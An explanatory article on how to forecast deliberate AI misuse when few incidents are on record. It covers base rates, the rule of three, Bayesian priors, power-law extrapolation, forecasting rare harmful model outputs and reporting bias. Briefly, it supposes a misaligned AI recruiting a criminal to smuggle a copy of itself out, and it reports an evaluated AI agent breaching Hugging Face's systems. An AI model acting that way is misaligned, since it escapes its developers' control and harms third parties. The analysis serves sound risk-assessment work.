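# Forecasting AI misuse when few incidents have been recorded

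## What a misuse forecast predicts and why the record is thin

Forecasting AI misuse means estimating how likely people are to deliberately use AI systems to cause harm, how often they will do so, and how much damage will follow. AI companies need these estimates to decide which safeguards a model requires and who may use it. Governments need them to decide what to regulate and what to defend. Both usually have to decide before the harm has occurred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed.

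Forecasters have borrowed methods from fields with similar problems, including the statistics of rare disasters, intelligence analysis, scenario planning and forecasting tournaments. All of these methods require forecasters to know what to count.

### What counts as misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. An incident is a recorded event in which misuse caused harm or nearly did. Near misses are worth including because a database of completed harms would omit them. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who planned a wide-scale attack through a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, using exploit code that Google believed AI had helped develop. Google found the code first and may have prevented the attack.

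*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates misuse from three other sources of harm, mainly by who has bad intent. In misuse, the user does. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will. Structural risks arise from interactions among many parties, with no single one at fault. Real cases can combine these categories. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle a copy of it out of the company.

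Their definition of misuse also requires that the user go against the developer's wishes. That makes sense for a company planning its own defences, but it is too narrow for a forecast of harm. A gang that builds its own attack tool hurts its victims just as much, but the definition excludes it because the gang is itself the developer.

Intent can be hard to establish while an event is unfolding. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that it had contained an intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent had taken many thousands of separate actions, and the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intrusion had happened during an evaluation of its own models. According to The Record's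 *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive then said he believed there had been "no malicious intent". A count of misuse incidents made before OpenAI's disclosure would have wrongly included this one. The breach is strong evidence of what AI agents can do to a real network, but it provides almost no evidence of how often people will choose to use them this way.

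The risk of misuse can rise as the risk of misalignment falls. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI systems with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A lower estimate of misalignment risk therefore doesn't justify a lower forecast of misuse.

Incident databases record misuse alongside other kinds of incidents. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) reviewed eight years of submissions to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, and sorted them into misuse, accidents, and security incidents, in which the AI system itself is the target. The categories overlap, since McGregor also treats misuse as a security incident when a company's model answers a request the company meant it to refuse. The total of 6,173 reports therefore includes more than misuse.

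### Motive, intent, capability and opportunity

In 2009 the US Department of Defense asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, whether anyone could anticipate catastrophic terrorism. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) starts from a scheme then common among threat analysts, in which an attack needs intent (the decision to act), capability (the skills, money, materials and tools) and opportunity (a target within reach and poorly guarded). Defenders can therefore prevent the attack by removing any one of the three.

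JASON recommended adding motive, borrowing criminal law's distinction between motive and intent. A grandson deep in debt has a motive to kill his rich grandmother, but no intent until he decides to do it. Intent may form shortly before an attack, and finding it is a job for tactical intelligence. Motives last longer, and researchers can study them through opinion polls and similar work.

Under this scheme, a finding about an AI model's capability is not enough to determine the danger. Suppose a new model doubles the number of people able to carry out some attack. The danger doubles only if the newly able people are as willing to attack as those who were able before and find targets as easily, and they may be less willing or more willing.

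Most of the hard evidence about AI misuse comes from tests of models, which bear on only part of one element of a misuse forecast. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment into plausibility (whether the system can do the task at all), performance (how well it does the task compared with other tools) and observed use (whether people actually use it this way). Tests address plausibility and performance, but testers often skip the comparison with other tools. In a 2023 exercise that attracted attention from policymakers, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary search engine, so it could not show uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the scale of harm, from using AI. Later studies that did make the comparison had less clear-cut results.

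Tests also tend to cover isolated skills. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most cyber evaluations do not ask a model to carry out an attack from start to finish, and success at one level of difficulty is a poor predictor of success at the next. One system, for example, placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking competition but solved nothing in a professional one. An attacker's capability also depends on laboratory access, money and patience, which no model test measures. Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. Goldstein and Sastry describe a "capability elicitation problem", in which testers who see a model fail cannot be sure it would still have failed with a better prompt or an added tool.

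### Why so few serious incidents are on record

An empty record can have at least four causes, and they call for different forecasts.

The event may be rare. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has started a self-sustaining epidemic. Such an attack requires people who both want indiscriminate death on that scale and have scarce skills, and many steps must then succeed. Epidemics are hard to hide, even if their origins can be disputed, so decades without a known attack of this kind are evidence that the rate was low before capable AI.

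Misuse may be missing from the record because it is hidden. Successful spies leave their victims unaware, so the public record of covert espionage consists of failures and leaks. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted a cyber espionage campaign that had used its models, which it could do because it monitors them. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that the company sees only misuse of its own products, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose openly available models to avoid being watched. The missing cases therefore probably differ from the visible ones, and collecting more visible cases does not make the sample representative.

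The record may be thin because the capability is new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, records no fully autonomous cyberattack in the real world. In the nearest case, AI did 80–90% of the work and humans stepped in at critical decisions. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) announced that a fully autonomous attack had occurred. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that the hackers had run intrusions with no human involved at any stage, from finding the software flaw to breaking in. For most of the earlier years without such an attack, nobody had the means to carry one out, so those years are almost useless for estimating the rate from now on.

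Finally, attackers may have the means but choose not to use them. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s US government analysts feared that publishing the source code of encryption software would let the Soviet Union break into American networks. That did not happen, and criminals instead used encryption to hide other crimes. An absence of incidents is awkward for a forecaster when attackers are merely choosing not to act, because no physical barrier prevents them. The absence may last indefinitely, or end as soon as one group sees another succeed.

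These causes can combine, and each results in few recorded incidents. All of them could contribute to the absence of a known AI-assisted biological attack. Some evidence helps to tell them apart. Model tests can show when a capability arrived, investigations give a rough idea of how much misuse goes undetected, and interviews with criminals or leaked chat logs show which tools they prefer.

None of this applies to fraud and phishing, which are common. Scammers clone the voices of relatives and executives, and some companies have lost millions in a single transfer. These harms are hard to measure because embarrassed victims often don't report them. Surveys can partly solve this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. The record is thin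 mainly for the most severe harms, and ordinary statistics can handle harms as frequent as these.

### Kinds of forecast

"How likely is AI misuse?" can't be answered until someone specifies what the number refers to. For an event that has never happened, it is usually the probability of a first occurrence by a given date. Such questions need exact wording, because two forecasters could agree on every fact and still disagree about who was right. One example is "Will there be a fully autonomous AI cyberattack before September 2026?" According to Google, the first came to light in November, which suggests the answer is no. But TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, about a different operation, had appeared on 13 August. The Hugging Face breach came even earlier, and it was autonomous but not misuse.

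For frequent events, a yearly count is more useful. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that figure from the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who was referring to nationally significant incidents. That is about 200 a year, including incidents that didn't involve AI, and the rate had been fairly steady for months. But rates can change. Attacks through flaws unknown to the software's maker averaged eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026, then reached 22 in August, according to Google figures cited by Otto. A forecast based on the 2025 rate would have been too low for August by a factor of nearly three.

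The size of harm is also hard to forecast because almost no actual case is close to the average. In a dataset JASON used, only 9,101 of 28,445 terrorist events between 1968 and mid-2006 killed anyone. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people, while the Beslan school siege of 2004, one of the worst of the others, killed about 400. When harms vary this much, it is better to forecast the chance of exceeding each of several thresholds, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, than to give one expected figure.

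A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else happens. NCSC analysts looking ahead to 2027 made a judgement of this form, without a number, when they wrote that the release of capable open-source models likely lowers the barrier to building similar tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of some attack is 30% if a company releases a certain model openly and 5% if it does not, and that the chance of release is 40%. The overall probability of the attack is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. To decide whether to release the model, the company needs to know the gap between 30% and 5%, and has little use for the 15%. It also needs to know how much of that gap the release itself would cause, since a world in which companies release such models may be more dangerous for other reasons.

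### Base rates and scores

Forecasts of any kind often start from the base rate, which is how often the event has happened in comparable past cases. Those cases are called the reference class, and the choice of reference class often determines the answer. JASON's terrorism data give about 740 events a year if every recorded attack counts, and about 240 if only deadly ones do. An attack on the scale of the one in New York happened once in 38.5 years, which implies a chance of roughly 23% in any ten years. JASON got about 7%, also with correct arithmetic, by fitting a curve to the sizes of all the deadly attacks and extending it to the largest.

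Choosing a reference class is harder for AI misuse. An AI-assisted biological attack is a terrorist attack, a biological attack, and a case of criminals first using a new technology, and each of these classes has its own base rate. There is no rule for choosing the right one, so the honest approach is to calculate several base rates and report the range.

There are two standard ways to judge a forecaster once the outcomes are known. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events given a 20% probability occur. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. One who always says 50%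 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose three forecasters each answer 100 questions about rare attacks, drawn from a reference class with a base rate of 2%. One assigns a probability of 0% to every question, another 2%, and the third 20%. Their Brier scores depend on how many attacks occur.

| Forecast on every question | No attacks | One attack | Two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
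| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.0100 | 0.0196 |
| 20% | 0.0400 | 0.0460 | 0.0520 |

A forecaster who always says 0% has a perfect score and perfect calibration until an attack happens, even with no knowledge of the subject. That forecaster then gets the worst possible score, 1, on the one question that mattered, but averaging across all the questions obscures the failure. Even with two attacks, exactly the number the base rate implies, the better forecaster leads by only 0.0004 in average score.

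Luck can easily erase a lead that small. If the true chance is 2% on each question and the events are independent, there is a 13% chance that no attack occurs in the whole set and a 40% chance that at most one does. So about two times in five, the forecaster with exactly the right number fails to beat the one who always says zero. This problem is a milder version of JASON's objection that nobody can validate a predictive model of events that have not yet occurred. Anyone who wants to know which forecasters to trust on severe misuse has to test them mostly on more common events, such as small attacks and near misses, and then argue that skill at predicting those carries over.

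## What few or no recorded incidents can show

An empty record makes high incident rates implausible, but it does not show that the risk is zero. The longer the record, the lower the rates it makes implausible. This inference assumes that the rate stayed the same and that somebody would have recorded any incident that happened. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI misuse.

### The rule of three

Suppose a certain kind of attack has not happened in T years. If attacks occur independently at a constant hazard rate of λ expected attacks per year, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). This probability falls as λ rises and reaches 5% when λT = 2.996, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For T = 20, the bound is 3/20, or 0.15 attacks a year.

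The same rule applies to a count of trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has treated n patients (with n above 30) without a particular complication can take 3/n as the maximum risk.

A bound of this kind can be far above the true rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the 167 patients given the new one has had such a reaction. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old one, so the record can't show that the new agent is as safe. Likewise, 20 years without an attack are compatible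 with a rate of one attack every ten years or one every thousand.

### The gamma-Poisson update

To estimate the rate rather than only bound it, a forecaster has to state a prior, meaning what they believed about the rate before looking at the record. The usual choice is a gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which works as if the forecaster had already seen *a* attacks in *b* years. After *n* attacks in *T* further years, the updated distribution is a gamma with parameters *a* + *n* and *b* + *T*, and the mean rate is (*a* + *n*)/(*b* + *T*). This is called the gamma-Poisson model because yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution when the rate is constant.

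Forecasters who want the prior to carry no information set b to zero but still have to choose a. *On Bayesian analysis of on-off measurements* (2016) gives the two common choices. The flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, has a = 1, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, has a = ½. With no attacks in 20 years, the flat prior gives a mean of 1/20, or 5% a year, and the Jeffreys prior gives 2.5%. The table adds two forecasters who start with more definite beliefs.

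| Prior | Mean yearly rate after 20 quiet years | 95% upper limit | Chance of an attack in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (a = 1, b = 0) | 5% | 15% | 33% |
| Jeffreys (a = ½, b = 0) | 2.5% | 9.6% | 18% |
| As if one attack in 5 years (a = 1, b = 5) | 4% | 12% | 29% |
| As if one attack in 80 years (a = 1, b = 80) | 1% | 3% | 9% |

All four forecasters have the same record of 20 years without an attack, but their estimates differ by a factor of five. If there had been ten attacks in that time, the flat and Jeffreys priors would have given 0.55 and 0.525 attacks a year, a difference too small to matter in practice. With no attacks, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Winkler and colleagues found the same for the contrast agent, where priors that statisticians commonly call uninformative put the upper limit anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%.

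They conclude that the forecaster should use a prior based on real knowledge. For the new contrast agent, they centred the prior on the old agent's risk and allowed a 5% chance that the new agent's risk was more than five times as high. After 167 patients with no events, this prior gives an estimated risk of 0.022% and an upper limit of 0.11%.

A prior can also come from a reference class. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) estimates how often generators and cables suddenly disconnect from a power grid. Some wind farms had no disconnections in four years of records. A rate of zero would have removed them from the risk calculation, however large they were, so the analysis gives each one a prior based on its type of technology. The estimate for a cable link with 53 disconnections depends almost entirely on its own record. Several reference classes are defensible for AI misuse,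 so a forecaster should repeat the calculation with a prior from each.

Using the upper bound instead of a best estimate can understate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out how likely she was to be ill, Smith and his colleagues needed the test's false-positive rate, but no false positives had been recorded. The rule-of-three upper bound, 3/13,000, implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their own estimate, 1/14,000, implied 5.3%, almost three times as high. Similarly, anyone who sets the rate of attacks before AI at its upper bound will understate how much AI has added if attacks later increase.

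### How a new capability shortens the record

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies this reasoning to the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived. If the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes were above about 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million. The paper offers no similar limit on the risk from nuclear or biological warfare, because our ancestors did not face it.

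The record for AI misuse is shorter for the same reason. Suppose AI systems have been able to help with a given type of attack for only two of the last 20 years. T is then 2 for the rate of AI-assisted attacks. The upper bound rises from 0.15 to 1.5 attacks a year, the flat prior's mean from 5% to 50%, and the Jeffreys prior's mean from 2.5% to 25%. The other 18 years are still evidence of how often people carry out such attacks without AI, and a forecaster can use them in the prior.

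More generally, an empty record limits the expected number of attacks over the whole period to about three. It does not limit how that total is spread across the years, and nearly all of it could fall in the last two. If a much more capable model comes out every year, the record for the newest capability never covers much more than one year, so the bound never falls much below three attacks a year, which is too high to be useful.

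### Extrapolating from small attacks to large ones

Forecasters with no record of large events can estimate how likely they are from how often smaller ones occur, as seismologists do with earthquakes. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, which JASON uses as its model case, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-point increase on the Richter scale. If this pattern continues beyond the largest earthquake on record, seismologists can use it to estimate the probability of a larger one. Insurers and the writers of building codes use such estimates.

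The number of deaths per terrorist attack appears to follow a similar pattern, called a power law. Under a power law the largest attacks are rare, whereas under a bell curve they would be practically impossible. The share of attacks that kill at least x people is proportional to x^−(α−1), so a smaller α means that large attacks are relatively more common. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, found α to be about 2.4 for attacks with ten or more deaths. At that value, attacks that kill at least 10x people are about 25 times (10^1.4) rarer than attacks that kill at least x.

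A study of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 estimated how likely it was that at least one would be as deadly as the attack on New York on 11 September 2001. The researchers removed that attack from the data, drew 10,000 new datasets at random from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each and averaged the results. This procedure, called a bootstrap, shows how much the estimate depends on the few large attacks that happened to occur. When the curve was a power law, each deadly attack had a chance of about 1 in 37,000 of being that large. Across 13,274 attacks the expected number is 0.36, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.36), or 30%.

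Two other curves fitted the data about as well and gave 11% and 19%. When Clauset and Woodard also let the data determine where the power law begins, its estimate rose to 35%. Their published range of 11–35% covers only the central estimates of the four models. The 90% interval around the 35% estimate alone runs from 18% to 67%. The study is good evidence that an attack on that scale was not a freak event, but it does not establish the probability precisely.

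Forecasting future attacks is harder, because the forecaster also has to know how many there will be. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. For 2012–2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19–46% chance of at least one attack on the scale of September 11 if there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year. With 400 a year the chance was 4–12%, and with 10,000 it was 64–94%. JASON's much lower estimate of about 7% for a decade was based on some 240 attacks a year. Putting 2,000 into JASON's formula gives 43%. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly because they use different expected numbers of attacks, which can't be estimated from a curve fitted to the sizes of attacks.

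Both forecasts also assume that large attacks come from the same process as small ones. JASON points out that different weapons have different curves, and that a weapon terrorists have never used, such as a nuclear bomb, does not appear in the data. AI raises the same problem. If it only makes attacks more frequent, a forecaster can adjust for that by increasing the number of attacks. If it makes large attacks easier relative to small ones, or makes a new kind possible, the old curve will underestimate the probability of a large attack.

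For some kinds of AI misuse, there is no trend to extrapolate. Data on thousands of voice-cloning frauds are almost useless for estimating the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, because fraud and epidemics have different causes. Extrapolating from small incidents to large ones is more reasonable for cyberattacks, since an attack on one clinic and an attack on a national hospital network can have similar causes. For bioterrorism, JASON suggested collecting data on intermediate events, such as hoaxes, statements of intent, attempts to acquire restricted materials and failed attacks, and then checking whether they correlate with successful small attacks. These data are also distorted, because some groups hide their capabilities and others exaggerate them.

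### Forecasting rare outputs from an AI model

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from small samples to predict how AI models will respond to harmful requests. A company might test a model on a thousand such requests before release, while deployed models handle billions of requests a day. If each harmful request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, a thousand tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but a million harmful requests will produce about ten dangerous answers.

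Most tests record only whether the model gave a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability p that each request would produce one. This makes a test more informative when the model refuses every request, because p can still be above zero. They take the ten requests with the highest p and calculate −log(−log p) for each. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest value of this quantity rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit the line and extend it to estimate how high p is likely to get in a much larger sample.

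They tested this method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. By that standard, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 is accurate if the true value is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Accuracy was lower across all sample sizes, with 72% of forecasts for the most dangerous single request coming that close. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The simpler method they used for comparison did worse, but a company relying on these forecasts would still be falsely reassured in many cases.

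The method assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test and that the people sending them do not adapt. Real attackers do adapt, for example by rephrasing a refused request or sharing a wording that worked.

Even a perfect forecast of this kind could not predict attacks. It takes the number of requests as given, so it can't show how many people will want the information. It also doesn't show whether they will choose this model, have the skill to use its answer, or carry out an attack. Like other tests of models, it covers only part of an attacker's capability.

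### Forecasts that nobody can validate

Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts by generating more requests and seeing what happened. Nobody can do that for a catastrophic attack. JASON concluded that it is impossible to validate a predictive model of events that have not occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". Even if a model were correct, nobody would know until the attack took place, when it would be too late to prevent it.

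The forecasts for 2012–2021 show how slowly evidence builds up. One model forecast a 19% chance of an attack on the scale of September 11 in that decade, and another forecast 46%, so the probability of no such attack was 81% under the first and 54% under the second. A decade without an attack is only 1.5 times as probable under the first model as under the second, a figure known as the likelihood ratio. It would take more than seven such decades in a row to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1.

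A single success is also weak evidence that a forecasting method works. JASON recalls that the Chinese government correctly predicted a large earthquake at Haicheng, then gave no warning of the 1976 earthquake that killed a quarter of a million people. In the late 1990s, China had more than thirty widely publicised earthquake warnings, all of them wrong.

JASON proposes modeling smaller, well-defined pieces that researchers can test. For example, a model might identify terrorist cells without trying to predict what each cell will do, and investigators could check how often it was right. For AI misuse, researchers can test how often an AI model gives dangerous answers, how much those answers help a novice, and how often a company catches people who ask for them. But testing each piece leaves the overall forecast untested, because someone still has to assume how the pieces fit together, or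 that small attacks have the same causes as large ones. JASON concedes that there would be no way to know if this last assumption were false.

The objection is strongest against predictions of a particular attack. JASON is more favourable to estimates of risk over long periods, such as those for earthquakes, and calculated one for terrorism. People who have to make decisions need such estimates, because a company that releases a model without estimating the risk is still acting as if the risk were low enough to accept. But JASON's argument leaves them no grounds for confidence in a forecast, so quoting 7% alone is unjustified when another reasonable count of attacks gives 43%.

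A forecaster can give the whole range and check whether the decision changes within it. If a safeguard is worth having at a 4% chance of catastrophe, the decision is the same at 46%. If it is worth having only above 20%, these statistics can't settle the decision, which will rest on judgement.

### How misuse becomes a recorded incident

So far the calculations have assumed a complete record. In practice, an incident reaches the public record only if somebody detects it, works out that AI was involved and discloses it. A simple model multiplies these steps:

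recorded incidents = true incidents × share detected × share of those attributed to AI × share of those disclosed

Suppose there are 1,000 incidents in a year. Victims or investigators detect half of them, attribute 40% of those to AI, and disclose 20% of the ones they attribute. The record then contains 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 40 incidents. If a new law or a change in company policy doubles the share disclosed to 40%, the record will contain 80 the next year, even though misuse has not changed. Anyone who extrapolates a rising count of recorded incidents is therefore extrapolating the combined effect of misuse, detection, attribution and disclosure.

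The number of recorded incidents allows only a rough estimate of how many occurred. If each of the three shares could be half or double its assumed value, 40 recorded incidents could mean anywhere from 125 to 8,000 real ones.

An empty record also becomes much weaker evidence. With these shares, each incident has a 4% chance of being recorded, so there is a 44% chance that none of 20 real incidents would be recorded. After twenty years without a recorded incident, the upper limit on recorded incidents is still 0.15 a year, but the limit on real ones is 0.15/0.04, or 3.75 a year. The shares vary with severity. Hardly anyone could miss a large epidemic, but investigators might never learn that the person who started it had used a chatbot.

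Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that the true number of incidents depends on how much people use AI and how often each use leads to harm. They recommend estimating the growth of each separately. Comparing one year with the next cancels out much of the reporting bias, but only if the bias stays the same. They recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100. The range from 125 to 8,000 spans a factor of 64, which is narrowly within that limit.

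New laws will lead companies to disclose a larger share of incidents, but mostly to governments. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a few leading developers and the most serious incidents, and they don't require public disclosure either. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents.

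### Where incident counts come from

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone. According to McGregor, human editors review every report, and people and software classify them together. Most of the material comes from the news. Several reports can describe the same incident, so the database's 6,173 reports represent far fewer incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 1,200 incidents from this database and 7,027 from a monitor run by the OECD. The database and the monitor define harm and incidents differently, so the gap is not evidence that AI harms were almost six times as common as the smaller count suggests.

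Even within one database, entries can cover very different numbers of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. This is a different problem from misuse, but incidents are counted in the same way. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries described two cases and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025, because some of the 2025 entries summarised many cases, including one that drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

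The OECD's monitor is largely automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard (an event that could have led to harm) or neither. Another step merges duplicates, but articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to enter the monitor as a separate event, so a long-running story can count more than once. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries, so comparisons across that date need care. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents.

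Both databases depend on journalists. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that such databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent those involving large, English-speaking companies. Press attention also changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), journalists report more incidents when the public becomes more interested in AI, but as AI becomes routine, they stop covering incidents that would once have been news. It suggests that the second effect is much larger, in which case a flat count could conceal rising misuse. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* partly avoids this problem by tracking each topic's share of coverage. But a surge of stories about deepfakes will lower the share for cyberattacks even if cyberattacks are as common as before.

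AI companies base their threat reports on monitoring of their own services. A company that finds an attacker using its model knows that AI was involved, which is the hardest thing to establish from news databases. But it may not know whether the attacker went on to harm anyone, and it decides which cases to publish. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that figures such as Anthropic's count of banned accounts reflect investment in detection and include harms that the company prevented. A company that hires more investigators will therefore report more misuse, even if its users are no more dangerous than those of a company that hardly looks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse the incident data that developers keep to themselves. To turn a company's published cases into a rate, a forecaster would need to know how much activity it examined, what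 share of misuse its tools catch and whether those tools changed between reports.

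## Stating likelihood, confidence and ignorance separately

Words often fail to convey a forecaster's estimate to the people who will act on it. In March 1951, US intelligence agencies told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds he had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had all agreed to the wording. The lowest odds they gave were 20 to 80, and the highest were 80 to 20.

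Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were good.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied five phrases to numbers, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) to "almost certain" (about 93%). They had first tried eleven phrases, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They reserved the word "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, so Kent was already distinguishing ignorance from a middling probability. He also noticed that calling a 30% chance of something dangerous "improbable" makes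 it sound negligible, even though it matters a great deal.

### The American and British scales

Kent never persuaded his colleagues to adopt the table officially. Standard scales spread only after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 Iraq war. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that nearly all intelligence organisations that set rules for communicating probability then chose fixed phrases with numerical ranges. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) included the American scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British scale, the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA).

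| Directive 203 | Range | PHIA yardstick | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
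| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The two scales can give the same estimate different names. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The NCSC uses the British scale in its AI forecasts, so when it wrote of a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences did not keep up, it meant a 40–50% chance.

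Both scales are too coarse at low probabilities for forecasting severe misuse. "Remote chance" covers probabilities as different as 4% and 1 in 10,000. For an attack that would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 40,000 at the first probability and 100 at the second. The American scale has no term for anything below 1%.

### Why analysts state confidence separately

Analytic confidence describes how good the evidence behind a probability is. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a fair coin: most people would say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they have, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The rating helps readers judge how likely the estimate is to change.

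Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that a particular company will lose money to a voice-cloning scam next year, and a 5% chance that somebody will attempt a particular AI-assisted biological attack. Thousands of past frauds support the first estimate, while the second rests on a few experts' guesses. One new study could move the estimate for the biological attack to 1% or 15%, so people planning for it have more reason to pay for research than the company does.

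Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader could easily take "We have low confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that an attack is likely. It is clearer to write that an attack is unlikely and explain in another sentence why the evidence is weak.

Analysts have struggled to keep likelihood and confidence separate. The US National Intelligence University found in a paper released in 2024 that agencies disagreed about the criteria for each confidence level and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". Friedman and colleagues point to the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The assessment's key judgements used none of the standard terms for likelihood. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security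 Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought this less likely or only considered the evidence weaker.

Likelihood and confidence are also not fully independent. NIU calls it nonsensical, for example, for analysts to write that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then say that they have low confidence in this judgement. A forecast of near certainty needs good evidence, but a low probability needs less because most conceivable attacks do not happen in any given year. "Remote chance, low confidence" can therefore be a sensible forecast of misuse, but the probability probably comes from a base rate, which may be out of date if AI has since made the attack easier.

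### Words against numbers

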